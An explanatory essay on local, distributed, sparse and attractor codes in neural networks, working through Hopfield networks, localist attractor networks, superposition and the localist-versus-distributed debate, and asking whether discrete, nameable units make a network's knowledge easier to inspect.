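# Are neural networks built from discrete, nameable units more transparent than networks with distributed representations?

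## What is the difference between a local, a distributed and an attractor code?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit holds one number, its activity. Each connection between units also has a number, its weight, which is the strength of the connection. The units are usually arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the last gives the output, such as the label "dog". The layers in between are called hidden layers. A hidden unit multiplies each activity it receives by the weight of that connection, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that turns every negative number into zero. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are correct.

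Training therefore produces a working network and a very long list of weights, but no record of what any hidden unit is for. The network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982 had 30 units and 435 connections. Today's large language models can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers, according to *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular background to that year's Nobel Prize in Physics. To find out what such a network has learned, we have to work out how the activity of its units corresponds to things like dogs, words or colours. That correspondence is the network's code. It concerns activity, which changes with each input. Plaut and McClelland point out in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), a comment on a dispute in neuroscience, that the knowledge determining which units become active lies in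 the weights.

### Local, distributed and sparse codes

In a local code, one unit stands for one thing. In a distributed code, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things. Both definitions go back to the 1986 book chapter *Distributed Representations* by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. Later definitions, which Roy (2012) collects in *A theory of the brain*, emphasize that an observer can interpret a local unit on its own but has to know the state of other units to interpret a distributed one. A local unit can stand for a single object or for an abstraction, which is a category or property that many different inputs share. *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation* (Coltheart, 2017) distinguishes a unit that responds only to one's own grandmother from a unit that responds to all elderly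 ladies, and both are local.

Damage affects local and distributed codes differently. McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading has one unit for each word. Plaut and McClelland observe that if the unit for *time* is deleted, the model can no longer recognize *time* as a word. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to link 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings through a middle layer of 20 units, each of which took part in many words. After long training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. When they removed one of the middle units, errors typically rose slightly on several words, and no single word was lost.

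Whether a code is local also depends on which things it is taken to represent. The 1981 reading model has a layer of letter units below its word units. That layer is local for letters, since each unit stands for one letter in one position. It is distributed for words, because *time* activates four letter units and the unit for an initial *t* is active for every word that begins with *t*. People often leave out this qualification, which makes the term less precise. Feldman already complained in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986) that "distributed" covered everything from two units sharing a concept to every unit in the system sharing all concepts.

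Sparse codes lie between the extremes. Each thing activates a small share of the units, and different things activate different subsets. This lets a sparse code distinguish more things than a local code with the same number of units. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, note that a local code on N on-off units can distinguish at most N things, while a code free to use every combination can distinguish 2<sup>N</sup>. With 100 units, a local code can distinguish 100 things, a sparse code that always switches on exactly three units can distinguish 161,700, and a code that uses every combination can distinguish about 10<sup>30</sup>. A sparse code can still be hard to interpret, because a unit may respond to only a handful of things that are unrelated to one another. Plaut and McClelland give a biological example in which a single cell in a rat's or mouse's hippocampus can fire at quite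 unrelated places in two very similar environments.

### Four objects in three codes

Here are three ways a layer of units can represent a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle.

| Object | Four local units | Two units: colour, shape | The same two units, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Red circle | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| Blue square | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
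| Blue circle | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 |

The first code uses one unit for each object. The second uses only two units. One is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the other is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. This second code is distributed with respect to the objects and local with respect to colours and shapes. Olah (2023) works through similar codes for coloured shapes in *Distributed Representations* and calls this composition. The network builds each object from independent parts, which a person can understand one at a time.

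Composition limits what a unit in the next layer can compute. Suppose that unit should be active for the red square and the blue circle, but not for the red circle or the blue square. With four local units, positive weights from the red-square and blue-circle units are enough. With the colour and shape units, no choice of weights works. The red square and the blue circle always produce opposite sums, so both can exceed the threshold only if it is below zero. The red circle and the blue square also produce opposite sums, so both can stay under the threshold only if it is above zero.

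If we plot the second code with colour on the horizontal axis and shape on the vertical axis, the four objects are the corners of a square. Rotating the square 45 degrees clockwise while keeping the axes fixed gives the third code. The distances between objects stay the same, and no information is lost. For example, subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by 1.41 recovers the old colour value. But neither unit now represents colour or shape alone. When the first unit is at 0, the object is either the red circle or the blue square, which differ in both colour and shape.

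In some layers, this difference doesn't affect what the model computes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one can transform the activities in this way, undo the transformation in the weights that follow, and have an identical model, so there is no reason to expect a single unit in such a layer to mean anything in particular. The axes do matter in layers that apply a function to each unit separately. For example, if the function turns negative activities into zero, the colour-and-shape code becomes (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), and the four objects stay distinct. The rotated code becomes (1.41,0), (0,0), (0,1.41) and (0,0), so the red circle and the blue circle can no longer be told apart. Feldman rejected the claim that local and distributed codes are one code seen from different axes, partly for this reason, since thresholds break the linear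 algebra. He also argued that no single change of axes could give every concept its own unit unless the concepts were independent and therefore few, and that the two kinds of code differ radically in what a network can compute with them.

A rotated code still has as many units as properties, so the right rotation gives each property its own unit again. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions, so no rotation can give every feature its own unit. This works when only a few features are present at once, because they then seldom interfere. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition deliberately by training a small network to store five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when many were present at once, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when features were rare.

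An example with colours shows the problem with that overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, place red, green and blue on two units, as three arrows at equal angles. A dark red and a medium salmon then land on the same point, so they cannot be told apart from the two units' activities. If mixtures are limited to at most two of the three colours, each has its own point, but salmon and white are excluded because they need all three. Rare features are therefore the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning.

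### Attractors

So far we have described activity at one moment, but an attractor concerns how activity changes over time, in networks whose units keep acting on one another after the input has arrived. Hopfield pictured a ball in a landscape of hills and valleys. Wherever the ball starts, it rolls into the nearest valley and comes to rest at the bottom. The bottom is the attractor, a state to which the network's activity returns from nearby starting states, and the slopes that lead down to it are its basin. When Hopfield's network receives a smudged or half-erased version of an image it has stored, its activity will usually move, step by step, to the stored image.

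In an attractor code, the state the network settles into carries the meaning, wherever in the basin the activity began. Such a code can be described as distributed or local, depending on the level of description. Hopfield's units are like the pixels of the stored pictures. Each picture takes up all the units and each unit takes part in all the pictures, so the code is distributed at the level of single units. An observer can also treat the whole group as one element and consider only which basin it is in. An attractor unit is a unit, or a group treated as one, that is active when the network has settled into one particular attractor. At that level the code is local by construction, because each attractor has its own attractor unit.

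The network can settle into the wrong state. Hinton and colleagues ran 10,000 tests on their 20-word network with one middle unit missing, and it failed to recover the correct meaning 140 times. In 83 of those failures, it settled exactly on the meaning of another word, because the units for meaning influence one another and had turned a damaged pattern into the wrong stable one. The stable patterns can also change while the network is still learning. Small changes to many weights can gradually split one stable pattern into two slightly different ones. Hinton and colleagues regarded this as an advantage, since adding a new concept to a network of local units is an all-or-nothing step.

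### Discrete, local and nameable

A code can be discrete, local or nameable, and each property can occur without the other two, though discussions of these networks often conflate them. A code is discrete if its units have a finite set of states, local if one unit stands for one thing, and nameable if a person has a word for what the unit, or the pattern, stands for.

In *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, Spratling and Johnson (2004) use ASCII, the old computer code for text, as the standard example of a distributed code, because each bit is on for many different characters. Each bit is discrete, but only a whole pattern of bits is nameable, since it stands for one character, such as the letter A. The last bit is on for A, C and E, but also for 1, 3, 5 and the exclamation mark, and there is no everyday word for that collection.

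A feature can be nameable even when its code is neither local nor discrete. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language programs use to represent words, provide an example. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "woman" gives a direction that people readily call gender. Elhage and colleagues cite it as a typical feature of a layer in which no single unit is special. The code is not local, because the direction runs across many units, and it is not discrete, because a word can lie any distance along that direction.

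Locality alone is harder to illustrate, because the example must be something without a name. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, discovers a chemical structure that matters for folding but that no chemist yet understands. If one unit were devoted to that structure, and its activity rose smoothly with the strength of the evidence, the unit would be local without being discrete or nameable.

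Unlike being discrete or local, having a name depends on people as well as on the network. Spratling and Johnson argue that if a local code were one whose units have meaningful labels, then inventing words for the units of a distributed code would make it local without any change in the network. An attractor unit is discrete by definition and local with respect to its own attractor, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the attractor matches a concept, let alone one we have a word for.

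The question is whether a network whose units settle into discrete states, each standing for one nameable concept, is more transparent than a network that spreads each concept over many units. If it is, we should also determine how much of the gain comes from the discrete states, how much from giving each concept its own unit, and how much from the names.

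## How does a network settle into discrete states?

The Hopfield network is the simplest example of a network that settles into discrete states. Each unit connects to every other unit but not to itself, and the connection between two units has the same weight in both directions. In Hopfield's first version, each unit was 0 or 1, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains. Most later accounts use −1 and 1, which simplifies the arithmetic.

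### Storing a pattern and recalling it

A Hopfield network stores a pattern in its weights. For a single pattern, the weight between units i and j is the product of their states, w<sub>ij</sub> = s<sub>i</sub>s<sub>j</sub>, which is 1 if the states are the same and −1 if they differ. Suppose a network of four units stores (1, 1, −1, −1). The weight between the first and second units is 1, as is the weight between the third and fourth, and the other four weights are −1.

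To recall the pattern, we pick one unit, multiply the state of every other unit by the weight of its connection to that unit, and add up the results. The chosen unit becomes 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Then we pick another unit and continue until no unit changes.

Suppose the network starts at (1, 1, −1, 1), the stored pattern with the last unit wrong. The fourth unit receives −1 from each of the other three, a total of −3, so it flips to −1. The first three units receive totals of 1, 1 and −1, which match their current states. Only the fourth unit can change, so the network reaches the stored pattern whichever unit we update first.

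Hopfield gave each state of the network an energy, which is the height of the landscape at that point:

E = −½ Σ w<sub>ij</sub>s<sub>i</sub>s<sub>j</sub>

The sum counts each pair of units twice, hence the ½. A pair lowers the energy by 1 when its states agree with its weight and raises it by 1 when they don't. At (1, 1, −1, 1), three pairs agree and three disagree, so the energy is 0. After the flip, all six agree and the energy is −6. In general, a unit that flips to match its input lowers the energy by twice the size of that input. Because the energy never rises and the number of states is finite, the network eventually stops at a state called an attractor.

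This argument works only if the units change one at a time, as they do under the asynchronous updating that Hopfield (1982) used in *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities*. If we start at (1, 1, 1, 1) and update all four units together, each receives −1 and flips. Each then receives 1 and flips back, and the network alternates between these two states forever. If we update one unit at a time from the same start, the network reaches an attractor, but the update order determines which one. It ends at the stored pattern if the third or fourth unit goes first, and at (−1, −1, 1, 1) if the first or second does. The outcome depends on the update order in this way for six of the 16 possible states, and the other ten divide equally between the two basins.

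### Attractors that nobody stored

Storing any pattern in a Hopfield network also makes its opposite an attractor. Here the opposite is (−1, −1, 1, 1), which we did not store. Each weight is a product of two states, and reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged, so the opposite has the same energy, −6.

To store several patterns in one network, we calculate the weights for each pattern separately and add them up. Here are three patterns in a network of eight units, and a fourth state in which each unit takes the value it has in most of the three patterns.

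| State | Activity of the eight units | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −20 |
| Pattern B | 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 | −20 |
| Pattern C | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | −20 |
| Majority of A, B and C | 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1 | −12 |

The majority state is stable, though it matches each stored pattern in only six of eight units. It is a spurious attractor, one that corresponds to no stored pattern. This network has 14 attractors: the three stored patterns, their three opposites, and eight majority mixtures of the patterns or their opposites. In larger networks, the number of spurious attractors can grow exponentially with the number of stored patterns.

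The activity settles cleanly in all 14 cases, so someone trying to read the network can't take settling as a sign that a state means anything. The mixtures have higher energy than the stored patterns, but the opposites have exactly the same energy, so energy can't distinguish them from the stored patterns.

The network can also hold only a limited number of patterns. With this weight rule and random patterns, recall breaks down at about 138 patterns for every 1,000 units. When a network of that size is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern contributes 999 to each unit's input, in the right direction. The other 137 patterns together contribute a random amount, typically around 370. For roughly one unit in 300, the random amount outweighs the stored pattern's contribution and puts the unit in the wrong state, and each wrong unit makes further errors more likely. At the same ratio, Hopfield's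 original network of 30 units could hold about four patterns.

A network with discrete states doesn't necessarily have one unit per concept. In the eight-unit network, the first unit is 1 in all three stored patterns and in their majority, so we can't tell from its state which of the four the network has reached. The weights are no easier to read, because each one combines contributions from all three patterns. The weight between the first two units, for example, is 1, which is the sum of 1 from A, 1 from B and −1 from C. We have to compare the whole state with a list of the stored patterns, as with any distributed code. A network can also settle without having separate states to list. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) contrasts discrete attractor networks with continuous ones, whose attractors lie on a smooth surface with no gaps between them.

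### Giving each attractor its own unit

It is hard to train an ordinary attractor network to have exactly the attractors one wants, because every connection takes part in several of them. Zemel and Mozer (2001), in *Localist Attractor Networks*, avoided this by giving each attractor its own unit. Their network has n state units, which hold the current state y, and a separate set of attractor units. Attractor unit i has a centre c<sub>i</sub>, which is the state at the bottom of its basin, and a strength π<sub>i</sub>. Its activity q<sub>i</sub> is its share of the total pull on the state:

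q<sub>i</sub> = π<sub>i</sub> exp(−|y − c<sub>i</sub>|² / 2σ²) / Σ<sub>j</sub> π<sub>j</sub> exp(−|y − c<sub>j</sub>|² / 2σ²)

The shares add up to 1, and the attractors nearest to the current state get the most. The network then moves the state to a new position:

y<sub>new</sub> = αx + (1 − α) Σ<sub>i</sub> q<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub>

Here x is the input, and α is how strongly the input pulls on the state. The rest of the pull is towards the centres, in proportion to their shares.

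The number σ is the width of the basins. Suppose there are two equally strong attractors on a line, at −1 and 1, and the state is at 0.2. With a width of 1, the shares are 40% and 60%, so the pull is towards a blend near the middle. With a width of 0.3, they are about 1% and 99%. Zemel and Mozer don't fix the width in advance. The network works it out at each step, along with α:

σ² = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> q<sub>i</sub>|y − c<sub>i</sub>|²

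α = σ² / (σ² + σ<sub>z</sub>²)

The constant σ<sub>z</sub> represents how unreliable the input is assumed to be. As the state approaches one attractor's centre, the average distance shrinks, and so does the width. This increases the nearest attractor's share and reduces the input's influence, so the state moves even closer. With a fixed width, the state can settle midway between two attractors that are close together.

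Zemel and Mozer tested the shrinking width in a network with an attractor for each of 423 three-letter English words. The network reached an attractor for all but one of 1,000 random inputs. Another network, with 200 random attractors, started settling into spurious states only when they removed more than 85% of an input's features.

Zemel and Mozer call their network easier to interpret mainly because each parameter belongs to one attractor. One can build the network directly from a list of patterns, without training, and each number has a statistical meaning. For example, an attractor's strength is its probability before any input arrives. The competition between attractor units is also visible. When the input specified only that the middle letter was E, the units for all 54 words with that middle letter started out equally active. By the third step, the units for words ending in N or T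 were more active than the rest, and the network settled on PET. The network is also simple to edit. Given the non-word DEG, it settled on BEG, but when Zemel and Mozer made LEG 1.2 times as strong as the other words, it settled on LEG. They point out that strengthening one attractor in a distributed attractor network may have effects throughout the space.

The DEG example also shows that we can tell from an attractor unit's name where the network has ended up, but not which inputs end up there, because that depends on all the neighbouring attractors. BEG, PEG, LEG, DEN and DOG each share two letters with DEG, and the network settled on BEG because more of the stored words supported its letters. When Zemel and Mozer blended 65% of one person's face with 35% of another's, the network settled on the second person, because two other views of that person's face were also attractors.

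Modern Hopfield networks, which can store far more patterns than the 1982 version, use a very similar mechanism. *Meta Neural Coordination* (2023) traces them from Krotov and Hopfield in 2016, through Demircigil and colleagues in 2017, to a continuous version by Ramsauer and colleagues in 2021. They have a more sharply peaked energy function, and in some versions their capacity grows exponentially with the number of units. In the continuous version the new state is again Σ<sub>i</sub> q<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub>, with shares

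q<sub>i</sub> = exp(βc<sub>i</sub>·y) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(βc<sub>j</sub>·y)

If all the stored patterns have the same length, this update is identical to Zemel and Mozer's with equal strengths, a fixed width σ, no further pull from the input, and β = 1/σ².

The attention mechanism in transformers, the design behind today's large language models, has the same form but isn't a set of concept units. A transformer computes its "stored patterns" afresh from each text, so a high share corresponds to a position in that text, not an entry in a permanent list of concepts. Attention also usually takes only one step in each layer, and the result can blend many patterns.

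### Learning the structure from examples

Using a separate unit for every attractor is wasteful when the attractors share parts. Zemel and Mozer give the example of a network that has stored AX, BX, CX, AY and BY, and should also accept CY. Their own network has no unit for CY and therefore no attractor there. In a distributed network, CY could appear as a spurious attractor, which would be useful in this case. *In Search Of Articulated Attractors* (Noelle and Cottrell, 1996) studied when networks form such useful extra attractors, which it called articulated.

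Noelle and Cottrell built networks that had to remember the contents of two slots, each of which held one of five fillers. Each pattern had ten on-off values, five for each slot. A pattern was valid only if exactly one value was on in each group of five, so only 25 of the 1,024 possible patterns were valid. They trained the networks on some of the 25 and then counted the attractors.

In the first networks tested, the recurrent units, which act on one another over time, were also the output units, so training could compare them directly with the correct answer. Networks trained on at least half of the 25 valid patterns formed attractors for all of them and no spurious ones. Their weights were also easy to read. Each unit excited itself and inhibited the other four in its slot, while the weights between the two slots stayed close to zero, so a person could tell from the weights alone that there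 were two independent slots.

Noelle and Cottrell got much worse results when they moved the recurrent connections to a hidden layer, which standard training corrects only indirectly, by passing the error back through the weights that lead to the output. These networks didn't generalize, and often they didn't even form attractors for the patterns they had seen. Some formed as many as eight spurious attractors. With a more complete error calculation and other changes to the units and the training, the networks memorized the training patterns but still didn't generalize. About half of the hidden units were strongly active for any given pattern, with little sign of the two slots. This is a serious problem for the hope of transparent hidden layers, because training doesn't provide target values for hidden units.

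*Methods for Learning Articulated Attractors over Internal Representations* (Noelle and Zimdars, 1999) gives several reasons for the failure. During training, the network had ten steps to settle, and it learned to drift away from the right pattern so slowly that the error within those steps was very small. Such a small error did little to push the weights toward making the pattern truly stable. Sometimes the hidden layer also developed a local code, with one unit per filler, which made generalization harder. If two fillers had never appeared together in training, their units learned to inhibit each other, which ruled out a valid new combination.

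Noelle and Zimdars therefore stopped using the output error to set the inhibition between hidden units, and based it on which units were active together. They tried two rules:

- **Asymmetric Hebbian learning** sharply reduces the inhibition between two units when both are active, and slightly increases it when only one is. One joint appearance thus counts for much more than one separate appearance.
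- **Competitive inhibition learning** looks at the active units that inhibit an inactive one. It strengthens the inhibition from the strongest of them and weakens the rest, so that each unit ends up competing within a single slot.

With either rule, all 25 valid patterns became attractors once the training set included 15 or 16 of them. Both rules also produced spurious attractors, 96 with the asymmetric rule and 11 with the competitive one. The networks had learned the slots but also allowed invalid contents in them. With the asymmetric rule, each filler was a pair of neighbouring units, but a slot could also have a single active unit or be empty. That gives 11 possibilities per slot and 11 × 11 = 121 attractors, the 25 valid ones plus the 96 spurious ones. With the competitive rule, the only extra possibility was an empty slot, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 attractors, 25 valid and 11 spurious.

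A control experiment showed that counting correct attractors can be misleading. When Noelle and Zimdars trained the network for the asymmetric rule with ordinary error correction instead, it could also form attractors for all 25 valid patterns. But whenever it did, all 1,024 possible patterns were attractors, so the network had learned nothing about which patterns were valid. The competitive and asymmetric rules avoided this problem, but each worked only with a particular kind of hidden code. The competitive rule needed a local code, while the asymmetric rule needed fillers spread over several units.

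### Attractor layers in deep networks

Twenty years later, in *State-Reification Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2019) found a way to train attractors at a hidden layer with the usual error correction by adding a second objective. After each step of a recurrent network, a small attractor network cleans up the hidden state before the next input arrives. It learns to do this by removing random noise added to hidden states. If h is a hidden state and r is the clean-up operation, training minimizes |r(h + noise) − h|² alongside the error on the main task.

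Lamb and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a sequence of ten binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. An ideal network needs only two states, "odd so far" and "even so far". They trained the networks on 256 of the 1,024 sequences, tested them on the rest, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The networks with the clean-up objective did better than ordinary recurrent networks. They also did better than networks that had the same extra units but trained only on the main task, so the gain came from the objective, not the extra units. On another task, recognizing symmetrical strings of symbols, the method removed up to 70% of the errors.

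The states became only somewhat more discrete. Lamb and colleagues divided the hidden activity into bins and measured its entropy, which is lower when a network uses fewer distinct states. The entropy fell from 4.03 to 3.70 on the odd-or-even task, a modest change for a problem that needs just two states. We also can't conclude from better accuracy that an attractor matches a concept a person would recognize.

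Training can produce fully discrete behaviour in very small networks. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (2026) reports that with a specially designed objective, the repulsive dead-zone loss, the error of a minimal recurrent network suddenly drops to zero as its dynamics lock into a stable attractor. The network then computes exact Boolean logic ("and", "or" and "not"). Earlier proofs that recurrent networks can carry out symbolic computation mostly relied on idealizations such as hand-set weights or infinitely precise numbers, whereas here ordinary training finds the solution. But Boolean logic is already discrete and its parts already have names, so this is a much easier case than a hidden layer that has to find its own categories in pictures or text.

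In *Discrete, compositional, and symbolic representations through attractor dynamics*, Nam, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual ways of making a network discrete, such as replacing its activity with the nearest entry in a codebook, assume the discreteness that needs explaining. Their model divides a continuous space into basins of attraction, and each attractor corresponds to a sequence of symbols. Sequences can combine the same symbols in different ways, so the model doesn't need a separate unit for every combination. It learns the symbols without supervision or a predefined list, so they have no names.

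### Attractors as symbols

A network that settles into one state at a time also has trouble with scenes that contain several things. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a code with units for colours and units for kinds of fruit. If the units for red, green, apple and pear are all active, the scene could contain a red apple and a green pear, but the colours could also be the other way round. Although each unit has a clear name, we can't tell which scene is meant unless something also records which properties belong together.

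*The Neuro-Symbolic Brain* (Lizée, 2022) describes a network with several groups of spiking neurons, called registers, each of which holds one symbol. A spiking neuron builds up its input over time and sends a brief pulse when the total reaches a threshold. Each symbol is a random pattern in which only a few neurons are active, and Lizée trains the connections within each register to make every symbol's pattern an attractor. When a register receives a noisy version of a pattern, the neurons with the most input fire first and inhibit the others, so the register settles into the clean pattern.

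Strengthening the connections from the active neurons in one register to the active neurons in another links their two symbols after a single exposure. When the first symbol appears again, the second register receives a blurred copy of the linked symbol and cleans it up. Resetting these connections to zero erases the link. Lizée used these parts to build a toy computer that runs programs in its own assembly language, and tested it on tasks such as adding two numbers digit by digit.

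In one experiment, a group of 3,000 neurons held 25,000 of these attractors, each with six active neurons. A Hopfield network of the same size could hold about 414 by the classical limit. But each of the 25,000 memories contains much less information. Specifying which six of the 3,000 neurons are active takes about 60 bits, while a dense on-off pattern takes 3,000, so the total amount stored is similar. Lizée also argues, without measurements, that there should be no spurious attractors, because random patterns have no meaningful parts in common that could recombine.

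These symbols are about as discrete as a neural state can be, but their patterns are completely uninformative because Lizée deliberately makes them random, so that a symbol gets its meaning only from its links to other symbols. To read a register, we need a list that matches patterns to symbols. Lizée's computer makes this easier by including neurons that each receive connections from all the neurons in one pattern and fire only when that pattern is active. Such a neuron is an attractor unit in physical form, and it gives a local reading of a distributed state. But someone has to know which pattern it should detect before connecting it.

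A Hopfield network also stops once it has settled, and its set of attractors is fixed. More recent designs address these two limits. *Ghost Attractor Networks* (2026) describes a sequence-generating network with basins, and the switching between them, built into its architecture. A ghost attractor is what remains of an attractor that has just lost its stability, so activity lingers there before moving on. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) presents a symbolic computer that is also a continuous system of coupled differential equations. When given a new set of features, it detects that no existing attractor fits and forms another to store them. Anyone who had labelled all the existing attractors would then have to work out what the new one stood for.

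## Why would one unit per concept make knowledge easier to inspect?

Programmers give variables names, such as "last_character_typed", so anyone who reads the program later can guess what each variable holds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) complained in *Deep Learning* that developers can identify a part of a neural network only by its position, for example as the i-th node in layer j. He wasn't sure how much this matters in the long run. A robust, self-contained system might not need to be readable, but people who have to debug a larger system or rely on a medical diagnosis may want to know how the network reached its answer.

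Giving each concept its own unit looks like a way to get the names back. *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), a short commentary in a debate among psychologists, puts the case most directly: distributed codes are normally closed to interpretation, while the meaning of what happens in a local network can be transparent. That "can" depends on several premises:

1. The layer has a finite set of states.
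2. Each state matches one concept.
3. A person can name that concept.
4. The network uses the unit as the name suggests. When the "dog" unit is active, for example, later units treat the input as a dog.
5. What the network knows about the concept lies in links between named units, so we can read it as statements, such as "dogs are animals".

If each unit has a finite number of states, matches a concept and has a name, we can label the network's current state. To read what the network has learned, we also need units that behave as their names suggest and links between them that we can interpret.

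The best-known advocates of local codes each defend only part of this argument. The psychologist Mike Page defends the match between units and concepts. In *Connectionist modelling in psychology* (2000), he argued that local units make a model localist, even if it also contains distributed codes. He requires at least one unit that responds most strongly to each familiar item of some type, such as each familiar word, and a network that uses that unit's lead over the others. Jeffrey Bowers, another psychologist, defends the same match for single neurons in the brain. Roy defends the idea that we can interpret a unit on its own, which is close to saying that we can name it. Marcus describes ordinary networks as lacking both readable labels and knowledge in the form of statements.

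None of these localist arguments assumes that the layer has a finite set of states. Page's units have graded activity, and he calls the all-or-nothing grandmother detector a caricature of his position. The case for discrete attractor units therefore adds a premise, the finite set of states, that localists never had to defend.

### What counts as a local unit?

In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers describes a local unit as coding for one familiar category, such as a well-known person, an object or a word. The unit may respond weakly to similar things, and the brain identifies the category when the unit's activity passes a threshold. Coltheart objected in a comment on the post that your grandmother is an individual, not a category, so even two researchers who take grandmother cells seriously disagree about what these cells represent.

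Roy uses a less strict definition, in which a unit is local if it has "meaning and interpretation" on its own, even if it helps represent many larger things. He therefore counts the letter units in the 1981 reading model as local without qualification.

Roy's most striking evidence is a 2010 experiment by Cerf and colleagues. In each of several epilepsy patients, they found four neurons that each responded selectively to a different picture. They then overlaid two of the pictures, each at 50% visibility, and asked the patient to concentrate on one. Every tenth of a second, a computer adjusted the mixture according to how fast the neurons were firing. The patients made the target picture fully visible in 596 of 864 trials, or 69%. Roy concludes that each neuron's firing had a meaning that an outside observer could read without knowing the state of the others. But the computer compared the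 neurons' firing rates, and the experiment used only a few pictures, so a neuron that also responded to a hundred other things could have worked equally well.

A unit can meet one definition without meeting the other. Roy cites a neuron that fired for a spider and a snake but for no other animals in the test. If we can interpret that neuron on its own, it meets his definition. To apply Bowers's definition, we would have to know whether the neuron coded for both animals or coded for one and merely responded to the other.

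Plaut and McClelland doubt that anyone could show that a neuron codes for only one thing. In one study of monkeys, one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. It might also have responded to faces the monkeys weren't shown, or it might have been responding to a feature that happened to be distinctive among those 27. To be certain, researchers would have to test the neuron on every possible thing. Plaut and McClelland also cite an estimate that each neuron in the medial temporal lobe, the region where the most selective human neurons have been found, may respond to 50 to 150 objects.

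Plaut and McClelland's deeper objection concerns the word "thing". Bowers eats a particular piece of toast only once, so he can't recognize it with a unit that learned about that piece. He must rely on what he learned from earlier pieces, which means an interesting local unit has to stand for a class. But toast varies with the bread, the toasting and the topping. However finely a localist divides the class, some further distinction will matter in some situation, and the unit will be in the same state on both sides of it. The alternative is to give every piece of toast its own unit, but recognizing a new piece then draws on many of these units together, which they say is no longer a local code.

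Bowers answered a version of this objection, that local codes would need a unit even for a particular tulip on McClelland's dining table. Bowers argued that the brain needs a unit for that tulip only if McClelland can tell it apart from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and the particular look of each flower may depend on which other neurons are active at the same time. This is a fair reply, but it is less helpful for inspecting the network, because whatever distinguishes one tulip from another is now in a pattern across many units. The label "tulip" is correct but leaves out details that the network may be using.

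Roy's definition has a different weakness, which involves the hippocampal cells that fire at unrelated places in different environments. In a reply published by the Lifeboat Foundation, Roy suggested that McClelland had perhaps inadvertently accepted the localist view by saying that such a cell can "represent" a place. But an observer who sees the cell fire can't tell which place it represents without knowing which environment the animal is in. If that information comes from other cells, we can't interpret this one on its own, so it doesn't meet Roy's definition.

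### Activity and knowledge

Part of the dispute comes from an ambiguity that Plaut and McClelland identify in Bowers's 2009 article. Bowers wrote that the question is whether a neuron "codes for" more than one thing, not whether it responds to more than one thing. Plaut and McClelland take "codes for" to be a claim about knowledge, which lies in the connections, while local and distributed codes are usually defined in terms of activity.

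In the 1981 reading model, the input *blur* strongly activates the unit for *blur* and partly activates the unit for *blue*. But the knowledge that *blur* is a word lies only in the connections between the *blur* unit and its four letters. Local knowledge can therefore produce activity spread over several units, so we can't tell from the activity alone how the network stores knowledge.

This model is close to the best case for the transparency argument. The links into the *blur* unit amount to the statement that b in first place, l in second, u in third and r in fourth spell *blur*. Anyone who knows the units' names can check this in a few seconds.

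Even here, the output depends on more than one unit. In a 2011 email debate for the IJCNN panel *Brain-Mind Architectures*, McClelland pointed out that when the model processes a string of letters, the units for similar words also take part. This is how the model handles strings that look like words but aren't. No unit stands for such a string, so to predict how the model will treat it, we have to calculate the combined effect of all the units for similar words, even though each of those units has a clear label.

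### A readable vocabulary and a readable body of knowledge

In a larger network, reading the knowledge in the links can take far longer than reading the vocabulary of unit names. Suppose a network has 1,000 units, each with a correct one-word name. Someone could read all the names in an hour. But each unit can link to each of the other 999, which makes 999,000 possible directed links. At ten seconds per link, reading them all would take nearly 350 eight-hour days. With 2,000 units, there would be almost four million possible links.

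Names help because a link from "dog" to "animal" means more to us than a link from unit 417 to unit 802, and we can look up one concept without reading everything else. "Dog" has at most 1,998 links in and out, which would take about five and a half hours to read. If each unit had only ten incoming links, a person could read all 10,000 links in the network in 28 hours. So the argument depends on sparse links as well as named units, and having one unit per concept doesn't make the links sparse.

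We also can't read a unit's rule from a single link, because the rule depends on all the unit's incoming links and its threshold. Suppose the unit "bird" receives a weight of 3 from "feathers", 2 from "beak" and 2 from "wings", and becomes active when the total reaches 4. Any two of the three features are enough to activate it and no single feature is, so the extra weight on feathers makes no difference. If we raise the threshold to 5 and leave the links unchanged, the rule becomes "feathers and at least one of the others". Both rules are easy to put into words, but with 20 incoming links there are more than a million combinations of active and inactive inputs, and a short rule may not exist.

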